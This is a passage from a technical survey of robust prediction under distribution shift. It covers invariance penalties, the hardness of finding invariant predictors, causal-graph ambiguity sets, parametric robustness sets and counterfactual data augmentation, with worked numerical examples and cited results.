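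### A penalty on features whose relation to the target varies

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, measure the differences between environments one feature at a time. They rescale each feature to a pooled variance of 1, regress $Y$ on that feature alone in each environment, and compare the coefficients. If $\beta_j^e$ is the coefficient in environment $e$ and $\beta_j$ the pooled one, the weight of feature $j$ is

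$$w_j=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{|\mathcal E|}\sum_e\mathrm{Var}_e(X_j)\,(\beta_j^e-\beta_j)^2}.$$

They then minimize half the average risk plus $\gamma\sum_jw_j|b_j|$. This is the lasso with a separate penalty for each feature, and a feature whose coefficient never changes has no penalty.

The ambiguity set fixes the second moments of the features at their pooled values and lets each $\mathbb E[X_jY]$ move by up to $\gamma w_j$. The loss is again $(Y-b^\top X)^2-Y^2$, the squared error minus that of a constant guess of zero. Its average is $b^\top\Sigma b-2b^\top\mathbb E[XY]$, where $\Sigma$ is the second-moment matrix of the features. The opponent can raise this by at most $2\gamma w_j|b_j|$ for each feature, which gives the penalty. The set allows no shift in $\mathbb E[X_jY]$ for invariant features and the largest shifts for features whose relation to $Y$ varied most.

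In the two-feature example, the exposure has weight zero because its coefficient is 1 in both A and B. The thermometer's coefficient falls from 0.67 in A to 0.5 in B. In the original units, the covariance between reading and severity can differ from its training value of 2 by up to $0.29\gamma$ within the set. At $\gamma=1.3$ the solution is (0.75, 0.25). At $\gamma$ of about 3.5 the covariance can fall to 1, where the reading adds no information about severity beyond the exposure, and for larger $\gamma$ the solution stays at exactly (1, 0). DRIG and causal regularization reach that predictor only in the limit.

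However, the set does not contain the shift that motivated it. Noisier thermometers change the variance of the readings but not their covariance with severity, whereas the shifts in this set change the covariance but not the variance. The two approaches produce the same path of predictors here, but for different distributions.

Gu and colleagues illustrate the method with one cause of $Y$ and two effects. All features have variance 1, and $Y$ has variance 2:

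| Feature | Relation in environment 1 | Relation in environment 2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ | Cause of $Y$, effect 1 | The same | 0 |
| $X_2$ | Effect of $Y$, strength 2/3 | Strength 1/2 | 1/6 |
| $X_3$ | Effect of $Y$, strength 2/3 | Strength 1/4 | 5/12 |

(The article prints 1/4 for the last weight, but its formula gives 5/12.) Pooled least squares gives the coefficients (0.43, 0.75, 0.29). As $\gamma$ rises, the solution moves continuously from there to (1, 0, 0), which it reaches at $\gamma=3.5$. In between, it still uses the effects of $Y$, which helps if their relations to $Y$ weaken but don't disappear.

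A method that regresses on one feature at a time can wrongly penalize causes that are correlated. Suppose $Y$ is the sum of two causes, each with variance 1, plus noise. If the causes' correlation is 0.2 in one environment and 0.6 in another, the coefficient from regressing $Y$ on either cause alone changes from 1.2 to 1.6. The method then penalizes both causes, although $Y$ depends on them in the same way in both environments. Gu and colleagues therefore allow regressions on up to $k$ features at once and set each feature's penalty weight to the smallest variation found in any such group that contains it. With $k=2$, both causes get a penalty weight of zero. For 25 features this takes 325 regressions, far fewer than a search through all subsets.

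A small $k$ is enough only if each cause belongs to some small group with stable coefficients. Without such a condition, the search can be intractable.

### Why finding an invariant predictor is hard

Gu and colleagues prove this for linear prediction with just two environments and exact knowledge of all second moments. The question is whether some set of features has the same nonzero least squares coefficients in both environments. They show that it is NP-hard by translating a standard hard problem, 3SAT, into it. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three statements to be true, and the task is to decide whether all the clauses can hold together. The translation works as follows:

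1. Each clause has seven ways to be true, since only one of the eight combinations of true and false violates it. Create one feature for each way. With $k$ clauses this makes $7k$ features, and one extra feature brings the total to $7k+1$.
2. In environment 1, make all features uncorrelated and choose their covariances with $Y$ so that each has coefficient 1, whichever others are included.
3. In environment 2, add a correlation between any two features that belong to the same clause or contradict each other, for example because one needs a statement to be true and the other needs it to be false. If a chosen set contains such a pair, the coefficients can no longer all be 1.
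4. Set the covariances of the extra feature so that the coefficients match only if the set contains it and exactly $k$ others.

An invariant set therefore represents a consistent choice of one way to make each clause true, which is a solution to the 3SAT problem. Every solution corresponds to exactly one invariant set. A fast method for finding invariant sets would solve 3SAT quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP.

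The problem remains hard even when it has at most one answer and the exact moments are given. Approximation doesn't help much, because no fast algorithm can guarantee a small relative error for every such problem. Sparse regression is easier in this respect, because fast methods such as the lasso still predict reasonably well when they select the wrong variables.

This is a worst-case bound, and the proof uses highly contrived environments, but the result shows what the other methods in this family gain from their assumptions. If the environments differ by additive shifts to one linear system, do not shift $Y$ directly, and vary enough, the causal coefficients solve the linear equations $G_\Delta b=c_\Delta$, so no search over subsets is necessary. If those assumptions fail, DRIG and causal regularization still return an answer quickly, but that answer may not be an invariant predictor.

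### Unobserved anchors and nonlinear models

The variable that causes a shift is often missing from the data, but a related variable, or proxy, is available. Suppose each thermometer's offset depends on its battery charge, which has variance 1, and each unit of charge raises the reading by one unit. With the charge as the anchor, $\gamma=2$ gives the solution (0.75, 0.25). If the data instead contain only a crude battery gauge, half of the gauge's variance might be measurement error. Oberst and colleagues show that using such a proxy in place of the anchor shrinks the ambiguity set. For a single anchor of variance 1, the largest mean square of the anchor that the set covers falls from $\gamma$ to $1+(\gamma-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the anchor. Here it falls from 2 to 1.5, and the solution becomes (0.71, 0.29).

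A modeler who knew $\rho$ could compensate by raising $\gamma$, but $\rho$ generally cannot be identified from the features, the target and one proxy. With several anchors, even knowing $\rho$ may not be enough, because measurement error can distort the shape of the set as well as its size.

A second proxy with independent errors solves the problem. Let $r$ be the prediction error and $W_1$ and $W_2$ the two proxies. For a single anchor, the new penalty is

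$$\frac{\mathbb E[rW_1]\,\mathbb E[rW_2]}{\mathbb E[W_1W_2]}.$$

The measurement errors average out in all three products, so the penalty equals the one the true anchor would give. With several anchors, each of the two proxies must respond to every direction in which the anchors vary. One such proxy is enough to protect against unlimited shifts, because measurement error weakens the penalty without changing where it is zero.

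Extending the guarantees to nonlinear models requires a different kind of assumption. Sola and colleagues assume that an unknown function maps the features to a smaller number of latent variables, and that these variables and $Y$ follow linear equations with additive shifts. To find the latent variables, they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs data. They then apply DRIG to the latent variables it finds. The autoencoder can recover the true latent variables only up to an invertible linear map and a constant, but a linear predictor can absorb both.

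If the noise and the shifts have elliptical distributions, such as Gaussians, and the shifts affect the average of $Y$ only through the latent variables, this predictor has the smallest worst-case risk among all functions with finite mean square, linear or not. In a simulation with chi-square shifts, which are not elliptical, they found no sign of a marked loss in performance. Invariant risk minimization did worse than ordinary training in their simulations, and they suggest this may be because the shifts were of limited strength. The guarantee depends on finding the right latent variables and covers only shifts that are additive in them.

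## Specifying the set by which causal mechanisms may change

Anchor regression and its successors can only amplify shifts that already occur between training environments. A modeler who has one environment, or who expects a new kind of shift, can use a causal graph to state which mechanisms may change and by how much. In the two-feature example, a KL limit becomes useful when it applies only to the thermometer's mechanism. It can then give coefficients of about (0.92, 0.23), whereas a KL limit on the whole distribution gives the least-squares coefficients, (0.5, 0.5), whatever its size.

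### From a graph to an ambiguity set

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. In the example this gives $X_1\to Y\to X_2$.
2. Write the joint distribution as a product of mechanisms, one per variable:
$$p(x_1,y,x_2)=p(x_1)\,p(y\mid x_1)\,p(x_2\mid y).$$
This form assumes that no hidden variable influences two of the observed ones.
3. Mark the mechanisms that may change. If only the thermometers can change, every distribution in the set has the form $p(x_1)\,p(y\mid x_1)\,q(x_2\mid y)$.
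4. Limit how far each marked mechanism may move, for example with a divergence or with bounds on a few parameters.
5. Find the worst permitted change for each predictor, and choose the predictor with the smallest worst-case risk.

Suppose the modeler allows $q$ a KL divergence of 0.45, the value for added noise of variance 2. With Gaussian noise, the worst mechanism has the form $X_2:=aY+{}$noise of variance $s^2$, and the limit becomes

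$$(a-1)^2+\tfrac12(s^2-1-\ln s^2)\le0.45.$$

For given $a$ and $s$, the best predictor has risk $s^2/(a^2+s^2)$. Over the set, this risk is largest at about $a=0.36$ and $s^2=1.46$, where the thermometer responds only weakly to severity. The best predictor there is (0.92, 0.23). Because the set is convex, this predictor is also the minimax solution.

| Ambiguity set | Coefficients | Risk with noise of variance 2 added to the readings | Risk with weakly responding thermometers |
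|---|---|---|---|
| KL ball of radius 0.45 on the joint distribution | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.00 | 1.14 |
| KL limit of 0.45 on the thermometer's mechanism | (0.92, 0.23) | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Added noise of variance up to 2 | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Any change to the thermometer's mechanism | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The second set excludes the changes to severity that the joint ball allows. *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2023) similarly adds structure to a Wasserstein set that accounts for sampling error, to exclude implausible distributions while keeping the true one with high probability.

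The second set is still too broad if the modeler knows that the new thermometers will be noisy but correctly calibrated. The modeler can then let only the noise variance change, which gives the third row.

### Parametric robustness sets

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022) develop this option for nonlinear models in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*. For a given trained model, they search for the small, plausible change in causal mechanisms that most worsens its performance.

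In their main example, a model diagnoses a disease $Y$ from a patient's age $A$, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test ($O$), and the result $L$ if there is one. Doctors order more tests for sick patients, so the order itself is informative, and a hospital with a different testing policy could mislead the model. The mechanism for ordering is

$$P(O=1\mid A,Y)=\sigma(\eta(A,Y)),$$

where $\eta$ is the log-odds of a test and $\sigma$ converts log-odds to probabilities. A shift adds a chosen function to $\eta$, such as $\delta_0$ for healthy patients and $\delta_1$ for sick ones. Adding 1 to the log-odds turns a testing rate of 27% into 50%. The ambiguity set contains the distributions for all permitted values of $\delta=(\delta_0,\delta_1)$, with the other mechanisms unchanged.

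The function $\eta$ can have any form, and several mechanisms can shift at once. Each shifting mechanism must belong to an exponential family, a class that includes Gaussian and Poisson distributions. This requirement does not restrict yes/no or categorical variables.

Every shifted distribution is a reweighting of the training distribution, so one could estimate its risk by weighting the training examples, a method known as importance sampling. But a few large weights can dominate the estimate, and finding the $\delta$ that maximizes it is generally NP-hard. Thams and colleagues therefore approximate the risk near $\delta=0$ by a quadratic. If the log-odds of a test change by the same $\delta$ for everyone, the approximation is

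$$\mathbb E[\ell]+\delta\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{cov}(\ell,O\mid A,Y)\big]+\tfrac{\delta^2}{2}\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{cov}(\ell,(O-p)^2\mid A,Y)\big],$$

where $p=P(O=1\mid A,Y)$. The first covariance is positive if, among patients of the same age and disease status, the model has higher losses on those with a test order. More testing then raises the risk. Both covariances are averages over the training distribution, and estimating them takes only ordinary regressions of the loss and the order on $A$ and $Y$.

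With several parameters, the two coefficients become a vector and a matrix. Maximizing the quadratic over all $\delta$ of length at most $\lambda$ is the trust region problem, which algorithms can solve in polynomial time even when the quadratic curves upward in some directions.

In the two-feature example, if all the thermometers read $\delta$ units too high, the approximation gives least squares a risk of $0.5+\delta^2/4$, which is exact. Thams and colleagues prove that it is always exact when the mean of a variable without causes shifts in a linear model with squared loss. In that case, anchor regression solves the worst-case problem. The approximation can underestimate the risk when the thermometers become noisier. If $\delta$ changes the inverse of the noise variance, the approximate risk under added noise of variance 2 is 0.78, while the true risk is 1.0.

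They tested the method on artificial faces from an image generator. The classifier predicted gender, and the shifts changed how eight other attributes, such as baldness and lipstick, depended on each other and on gender. This took 31 parameters. With $\lambda=2$, they compared the quadratic method with direct maximization of the importance-sampling estimate on 100 validation sets:

| | Quadratic approximation | Importance sampling |
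|---|---|---|
| True accuracy under the shift found (91.2% before) | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| Accuracy the method itself predicted | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| Average running time | 0.01 s | 2.14 s |

The quadratic method found the more harmful shift in 96% of the runs. In a typical run, the share of older women who were bald rose from 5% to 11%, and the share of young women wearing lipstick fell from 92% to 87%. None of 400 random shifts of the same size lowered accuracy as much.

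For larger shifts, the quadratic approximation overestimated the drop in accuracy. At $\lambda=10$, it predicted an accuracy of 46.6% when the true accuracy was 64.8%. Importance sampling estimated 62.5% for the same shift. But importance sampling was much less reliable for shifts chosen to maximize its own estimate of the loss, where it predicted an accuracy of 13.0% and the true accuracy was 59.6%. It therefore works better to find the shift with the quadratic approximation and then estimate its effect by importance sampling.

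### Worst-case subpopulations for one conditional

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020) avoid choosing a parametric form in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*. The user names the variables $W$ that may change and the variables $Z$ whose distribution must stay the same. The opponent then selects, based only on $W$ and $Z$, the fraction $\alpha$ of the population with the highest expected loss, and must take the same fraction at every value of $Z$. This amounts to applying CVaR separately at each value of $Z$.

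Let $\mu(W,Z)$ be the expected loss given $W$ and $Z$, and let $\eta(Z)$ be the threshold that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ from the rest at each value of $Z$. The worst-case risk is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\eta(Z)+\tfrac1\alpha\max\{\mu(W,Z)-\eta(Z),\,0\}\Big].$$

Machine learning can estimate both functions, but errors in those estimates would bias a simple plug-in estimate. Subbaswamy and colleagues add a correction term, after which the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ patients, even if the errors in the two estimated functions shrink more slowly.

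They applied this to a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with data from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital. They let the ordering of a laboratory test change but held the distribution of demographics and disease status fixed. When they instead let the distribution of all the features change, the worst 60% of patients had a very different age distribution from the original population.

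A second hospital had similar patients but ordered the test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at the first. In the first hospital's data, the worst 39% of patients also had an ordering rate of 23%, and the model's estimated accuracy on them was close to its real accuracy at the second hospital. This is encouraging, but the fraction was chosen using the second hospital's ordering rate, so the result does not show that one could have predicted the size of the shift.

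Thams and colleagues object that a fraction is hard to interpret. In a simplified version of their laboratory example, doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. A subpopulation of 27% can then consist entirely of healthy patients who were tested and sick patients who were not. A fraction that seems moderate therefore allows an unrealistic policy of testing every healthy patient and no sick ones.

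They describe how a modeler could consult experts and then use parametric limits to exclude such policies. In the same example, the model is 75% accurate. Without limits on $\delta$, the worst case is again that doctors test all the healthy patients and none of the sick ones, and accuracy falls to 16%. If the change in log-odds may differ by at most 1 between the two groups, the worst case is that nobody gets a test, and accuracy is 50%. If both groups must change equally and the overall testing rate can fall by at most 20 percentage points, accuracy is 69%. Each restriction raises the worst-case accuracy, so the final figure is reliable only if the experts had good reasons to exclude the other cases.

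### When the graph only bounds the risk

A modeler may also know which mechanisms can change but not by how much. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) use data from several training populations and a selection diagram. A selection diagram is a causal graph with extra nodes that point to each mechanism that may differ between a training population and the target population. Many causal models are usually consistent with the data and the diagram, and the worst-case risk is the highest target risk under any of them.

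For discrete variables, this is a finite problem. If $Y$ is binary and has one binary cause $X$, there are four possible rules for $Y$: always 0, always 1, copy $X$, or reverse $X$. When a hidden variable affects both $X$ and $Y$, eight probabilities describe the causal model, one for each combination of a value of $X$ and a rule for $Y$.

In one of their examples, the target shares its mechanism for $Y$ with the first training population and its mechanism for $X$ with the second. The first population determines how common each rule is, and the second determines how common each value of $X$ is. Neither determines how rules and values are paired in the target, so the risk can only be bounded from above, using a linear program. A classifier that predicts the opposite of $X$ has errors of 11% and 6% in the training populations and at most about 18% in the target. No other classifier has a lower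 worst-case error.

For larger problems, they represent each mechanism with a neural network and use the same network wherever the diagram shows that two populations share a mechanism. Their training method, Causal Robust Optimization, alternates between searching for the target population on which the current classifier does worst and retraining the classifier to do well on all the populations found so far.

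In another of their examples, $Y$ records whether an odd number of ten binary causes are present, except that a hidden variable reverses the answer 20% of the time. A feature $W$ almost always reveals the hidden variable in training, but its mechanism and the distribution of the causes may change. A feature $Z$ copies $Y$ 90% of the time and $W$ otherwise.

| What the classifier uses | Error in the training populations | Error in one possible target | Worst-case error found |
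|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and $W$ | 1% and 4% | 49% | 90% |
| The causes only | 20% and 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $Z$ only | 3% and 5% | 4% | 5% |

The equations allow an error of up to 10% for $Z$, which occurs when $W$ always disagrees with $Y$, so the search missed the true maximum. This is still half the worst-case error of the causal predictor. The relation between $Z$ and $Y$ varies with $W$, so a method that required exact invariance would discard $Z$.

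Jalaldoust and colleagues also used the colored digits, where the diagram lets the link between color and label change arbitrarily. The worst-case error was about 95% for ordinary training, 90% for group DRO and 65% for invariant risk minimization. It was 25% for Causal Robust Optimization, the same as for a classifier trained on gray images. They acknowledge that the comparison is uneven because only their method receives the diagram.

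*On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) applies partial transportability to the effects of actions. It requires bounds on an outcome's probability to be narrower than 0 to 1, since every probability lies in that range.

### Sets of noise distributions

A modeler who trusts the equations can keep them fixed and let only the distributions of the noise terms change. Ehyaei and colleagues used noise-based transport costs to do this for prediction. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) does it for relating a detailed causal model to a simpler one of the same system, such as a model of cells to a model of the organ they form.

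They look for a linear map from the detailed variables to the simple ones. Ideally, intervening on the cells and then applying the map gives the same distribution as making the corresponding intervention on the organ. The loss is the mismatch between the two, averaged over interventions. To make the map robust, they put a Wasserstein ball around the noise distribution of each model and minimize the worst-case loss over both balls:

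1. Solve the equations backward to recover the noise values behind each data point.
2. Move these values, within the budget, in the direction that increases the mismatch.
3. Adjust the map to reduce the mismatch, and repeat.

With a budget of zero, the map only has to work for the noise seen in training. As the budget grows without limit, it has to work for every noise distribution.

The table gives the average mismatch after they added noise to the test data:

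| Method | Battery manufacturing | Colored digits |
|---|---|---|
| Best competing method | 320.2 | 470.7 |
| Robust map, budget from a theoretical formula | 297.2 | 215.0 |
| Robust map, best budget in hindsight | 268.4 | 48.2 |

The battery results are uncertain, with standard deviations of about 140 to 170. In the linear simulations, the robust map did slightly worse than an ordinary one when nothing shifted.

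### What the modeler has to know

People rarely know the causal graph of a real system, which is the obvious objection to all these methods. Thams and colleagues reply that their method doesn't need the whole graph. The modeler must name the mechanisms that may change and the variables they depend on, and can leave the rest of the distribution unmodeled. In the laboratory example, the modeler needs to know that doctors order tests according to age and disease, but not how age affects the disease or how the disease affects the test result. For the faces, Thams and colleagues modeled the attributes but did not have to model how the attributes determine the pixels.

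The modeler does have to correctly identify the variables that the mechanism depends on. Suppose the modeler forgets age, changes $P(O\mid Y)$, and keeps the distribution of everything else given $O$ and $Y$. Thams and colleagues point out that this shift would alter the distribution of age, which a change in testing policy cannot do. If half of the sick patients with a test are over 65, compared with a fifth of those without one, then raising the testing rate among sick patients from 20% to 60% would raise the share of them over 65 from 26% to 38%. The modeler can still compute a worst-case risk over such shifts, but it does not describe the risk under any testing policy.

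Including too many variables is safer than including too few. Thams and colleagues let a shift in one variable depend on any additional variable that is not an effect of it. In the two-feature example, the reading error could then depend on exposure, perhaps because heavily exposed patients stay in a warmer ward. If each unit of exposure can raise or lower the reading by up to 1.41 units, the best predictor is again (0.75, 0.25), with a worst-case risk of 0.75.

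Reversing the arrows causes the same problem as leaving out age. With Gaussian noise, the graph $X_2\to Y\to X_1$ fits the training data as well as the true graph. A modeler who believes it and marks the thermometer as the mechanism that may change would change $p(x_2)$ and keep $p(y\mid x_2)$ and $p(x_1\mid y)$. Raising the variance of the readings from 3 to 5 would then raise the variance of exposure from 1 to 1.22, although new thermometers cannot change whom the patients had met. Least squares would appear optimal, with a risk of 0.5 whatever the distribution of the readings, but its actual risk under the noisier thermometers is 1.0.

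Even with the right graph, the modeler may mark the wrong mechanism as changeable. In the next table, each marked mechanism may gain noise of variance up to 2, and each actual change adds noise of variance 2.

| Marked mechanism | Coefficients | Promised worst-case risk | Risk if the thermometers change | Risk if the mechanism for severity changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
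| Severity | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.75 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Both | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Marking both mechanisms as changeable when only one changes raises the risk from 0.75 to 1.0, but the guaranteed bound still holds. Marking the wrong one raises the risk to 1.75, which exceeds the bound. Thams and colleagues similarly warn that the worst-case loss in their own method may be misleadingly low if the specified shifts leave out important real changes. Both mistakes increase the risk more when shifts are stronger. At a strength of 10, the risk is 3.0 with both mechanisms marked and 9.25 with the wrong one marked, compared with 0.92 for the right choice.

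A modeler who is unsure of the graph can include several graphs in the set. *Model Uncertainty and Correctability for Directed Graphical Models* (2021) starts from a baseline graph with its conditional distributions and allows both to vary. In the two-feature example, the modeler could combine the noisier thermometers under the true graph with the more variable readings under the reversed one. The best predictor is still (0.75, 0.25), because its risk under the reversed graph is at most 0.68. Including the reversed graph therefore does not raise the worst-case risk, whereas using only that graph would have led to least squares.

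## Approximating interventions by counterfactual data augmentation

A modeler can change the thermometer's mechanism by editing an equation, but nobody can write such an equation for an author's style or the background of a photograph, which is spread over many words or pixels. Counterfactual data augmentation instead adds copies of each training example that have the same label but a different value of the attribute that may shift. Everything the attribute does not affect stays the same. If the copies are accurate and cover every value equally often, ordinary training on them protects against any change in how the attribute relates to the label.

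### Why copies can stand in for interventions

Suppose a yes/no label is balanced and two yes/no features each predict it. The core feature, such as the animal's shape in the cow photographs, matches the label 80% of the time, and the spurious feature, such as the background, matches it 90% of the time. The two features are independent given the label. When they disagree, the spurious feature is right in 69% of cases, so ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on it. That classifier is 90% accurate in training but only 10% accurate if the background's relation to the label reverses.

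Counterfactual data augmentation adds one copy of each example with the spurious feature, the background, flipped. The background matches the label in 90% of the originals and 10% of the copies, so it matches in 50% of the combined data and no longer carries any information about the label. A classifier trained on the combined data uses only the core feature and is 80% accurate however the background changes.

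Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) prove a general version in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*. In their model, the label produces a core part of a text, and the text depends on that core and on an attribute, such as which caregiver wrote a medical note. The ambiguity set contains every distribution in which the attribute's relation to the label has changed and all other mechanisms are the same. They assume the core can be recovered exactly from the text.

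The proof resembles that of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues. The set includes a distribution where the attribute is uniform and independent of the label. The best classifier for that distribution uses only the core. Its error rate is the same for every distribution in the set, so no classifier has a lower worst-case error rate.

Training on one version of each example per attribute value minimizes the risk under exactly that distribution. Like the stable blanket, the resulting classifier keeps the effects of the label that the permitted interventions cannot change. The core is one such effect, so the classifier is not the causal predictor.

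Reweighting the originals has the same target, but it needs very unequal weights, which waste data. In the example, the weighted sample carries as much information as an unweighted sample 36% of its size, and this falls to 4% if the background matches the animal 99% of the time. Counterfactual copies avoid this loss. They encode knowledge of how the attribute affects the text, and Feder and colleagues stress that they are not extra independent data. Unlike reweighting, copies can also add combinations that are missing from the originals, such as a cow in snow. Christiansen and colleagues accordingly view augmentation as a way to widen the range of the features.

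When a copy changes the attribute, it must also change everything the attribute affects. In the earlier example where room temperature is recorded, a copy with a warmer room needs a higher thermometer reading. Otherwise, training would weaken the model's correction for temperature.

### Averaging, taking the worst and penalizing differences

Let $x_i(a)$ be the version of example $i$ with attribute value $a$, and suppose there are $N$ examples and $K$ values. The modeler can use the versions in three ways:

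- Averaging minimizes $\frac{1}{NK}\sum_i\sum_a\ell(y_i,f(x_i(a)))$.
- The worst-case version minimizes $\max_a\frac1N\sum_i\ell(y_i,f(x_i(a)))$.
- A within-group penalty minimizes the average loss on the originals plus $\lambda\,\frac1N\sum_i\mathrm{Var}_a\big(f(x_i(a))\big)$.

The penalty comes from *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, 2017). It is zero only if the predictor gives the same output for all versions of an example, a property called counterfactual invariance. This is stricter than equal risks. The predictor $0.56X_1+0.44X_2-0.22$ has the same risk in both hospitals when one hospital's thermometers read a unit too high, but its output changes by 0.44 for each unit change in the reading.

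All three methods select the same predictor if the one with the lowest average loss is counterfactually invariant. That predictor's worst-case loss equals its average loss, and every other predictor's worst-case loss is at least its own average, so none can do better in the worst case. An unlimited penalty allows only invariant predictors. Their loss on the originals equals their average loss over all versions, so the penalty also selects the predictor with the lowest average loss. In the classification example, that predictor is invariant if the flips are perfect.

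The condition fails in the two-feature example. Suppose each patient gets one copy whose thermometer reading has added noise of variance 4. Minimizing the average loss over the originals and copies gives coefficients (0.75, 0.25), and minimizing the larger of the two groups' losses gives (0.83, 0.17). Depending on $\lambda$, the penalty can give any predictor on the path from least squares to the causal predictor.

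The methods also give different results when the copies do not break the correlation. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen trained a network to detect eyeglasses in photographs of celebrities, after lowering the image quality of the photographs with glasses. The network's error rate was 2% on similar test images and 65% when the photographs without glasses had the lower quality. They then added 5,000 copies of photographs with glasses, at low but slightly varying quality. Pooling these copies with the originals made almost no difference, because low quality still went with glasses. Penalizing differences between each original and its copy cut the 65% error rate to 13%.

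The pairs can also occur naturally in the data. When Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen grouped different photographs of the same person, the error was 28%, higher than with copies because such photographs differ in much more than quality. In a test with drawings of adults and children, where children moved more in the training images, grouping 50 pairs among 20,000 images reduced the error from 41% to 9% when this relation was reversed.

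They connect the penalty to a Wasserstein ball in which only the "style" features (those that may shift) can move, given the label and the object's identity. The transport cost measures each move relative to the natural variation of those features. For small budgets $\xi$ and small natural variation, the worst-case loss is approximately

$$\mathbb E[\ell]+\sqrt\xi\;\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{sd}(\ell\mid Y,\mathrm{ID})\big],$$

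where ID identifies the object and sd is the standard deviation. This version penalizes variation in the loss instead of the prediction. For unlimited shifts, they prove a separate result for logistic regression when the style features enter the image linearly. With an unlimited penalty and enough grouped examples, the worst-case loss approaches the lowest possible value as the sample grows, whereas it is infinite for ordinary training.

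### When edits fail

In practice, some copies still contain the cue that the edit was meant to change. Suppose each flip in the classification example succeeds with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves the example unchanged. The spurious feature's accuracy is then $0.9-0.8q$ on the copies and $0.9-0.4q$ on the combined data. The 0-1 decision switches to the core feature once $q$ exceeds 0.25, because the spurious feature's accuracy on the combined data is then below 0.8.

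The predicted probabilities change more slowly. In the next table, log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, and in the worst case the spurious feature is always wrong.

| Share of successful flips, $q$ | Reliability of the spurious feature | Predicted probability that the core feature is right when the two disagree | Worst-case accuracy | Worst-case log loss |
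|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 31% | 0% | 1.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 47% | 0% | 1.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 53% | 80% | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 63% | 80% | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 73% | 80% | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |

An accuracy test cannot distinguish $q=0.3$ from $q=1$, although the classifier at $q=0.3$ still uses the spurious feature to compute its probabilities. If the core feature were missing from an example, that classifier would base its prediction on the spurious feature.

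Edits can also change too much. Suppose every edit flips the spurious feature, but a fifth of them also reverse the core feature. The classifier still follows the core feature, but it now assigns that feature a 72% chance of being right when the two features agree and 77% when they disagree. The faulty edits have made the classifier depend weakly on the spurious feature in the opposite direction.

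The within-pair penalty handles failed flips better. A failed flip produces two identical versions, which add nothing to the penalty, so a strong enough penalty removes the spurious feature for any $q$ above zero. But the penalty is more sensitive to edits that damage the core feature, because the versions then differ in both features and an unlimited penalty removes both.

### Edits written by people

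Early work on text used human editors, who changed the label and kept the spurious features rather than the reverse. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of film reviews without unnecessary changes. Each spurious word therefore appears equally often with both labels. In the classification example, this also brings the spurious feature's reliability to 50%.

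They collected 2,440 edited reviews and several thousand edited sentence pairs, at a total cost of $10,778. Each review took about five minutes. The table shows accuracy for a linear classifier and for BERT, a pretrained language model:

| Training reviews | Linear, original reviews | Linear, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 originals | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
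| 1,707 edited | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| As many originals as both together | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The linear classifier trained on the original reviews had treated "horror" as a negative word and "romantic" as a positive one, and both associations disappeared in the combined data. BERT trained on the combined data also did better on reviews from other sources than BERT trained on the same number of original reviews, for example 85.1% against 80.0% on Amazon products.

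Later tests on natural language inference, the task in MultiNLI, were less favorable. In this task, the first sentence is called the premise and the second the hypothesis. One paper that used SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, has its main finding as its title: *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020). The edited data sometimes even made models less robust to difficult examples.

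Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why. If an edit flips the label but changes only one of several core features, the others stay the same while the label changes, as a spurious feature would. Suppose three core features are each independently right 80% of the time, so that their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If the editors change only the first, the other two are right in 80% of the originals but only 20% of the edited copies, so training drops them and accuracy falls to 80%.

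In a linear model with equally strong core and spurious signals, Joshi and He prove that augmentation does more harm than good when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the core signal. They measure harm by how much predictions differ from those of the ideal robust model when the spurious features are unrelated to the label.

They then sorted the human edits by type and trained each model on 1,400 sentences. Compared with training on ordinary data, training on edits that only inserted words raised accuracy on other insertions from 74.9% to 79.3%, but lowered accuracy on examples edited by changing a negation from 69.3% to 55.0%. Using more types of edit, with the same total number of examples, improved accuracy on a different dataset.

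The human edits also strengthened an existing bias, since sentences with "not" or "no" were contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the original. On examples that contain a negation word but are not contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training on the edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary data. Asking editors for minimal edits therefore does not guarantee that they change only the intended features, because their own habits also affect the edits.

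### Using causal structure to guide the edits

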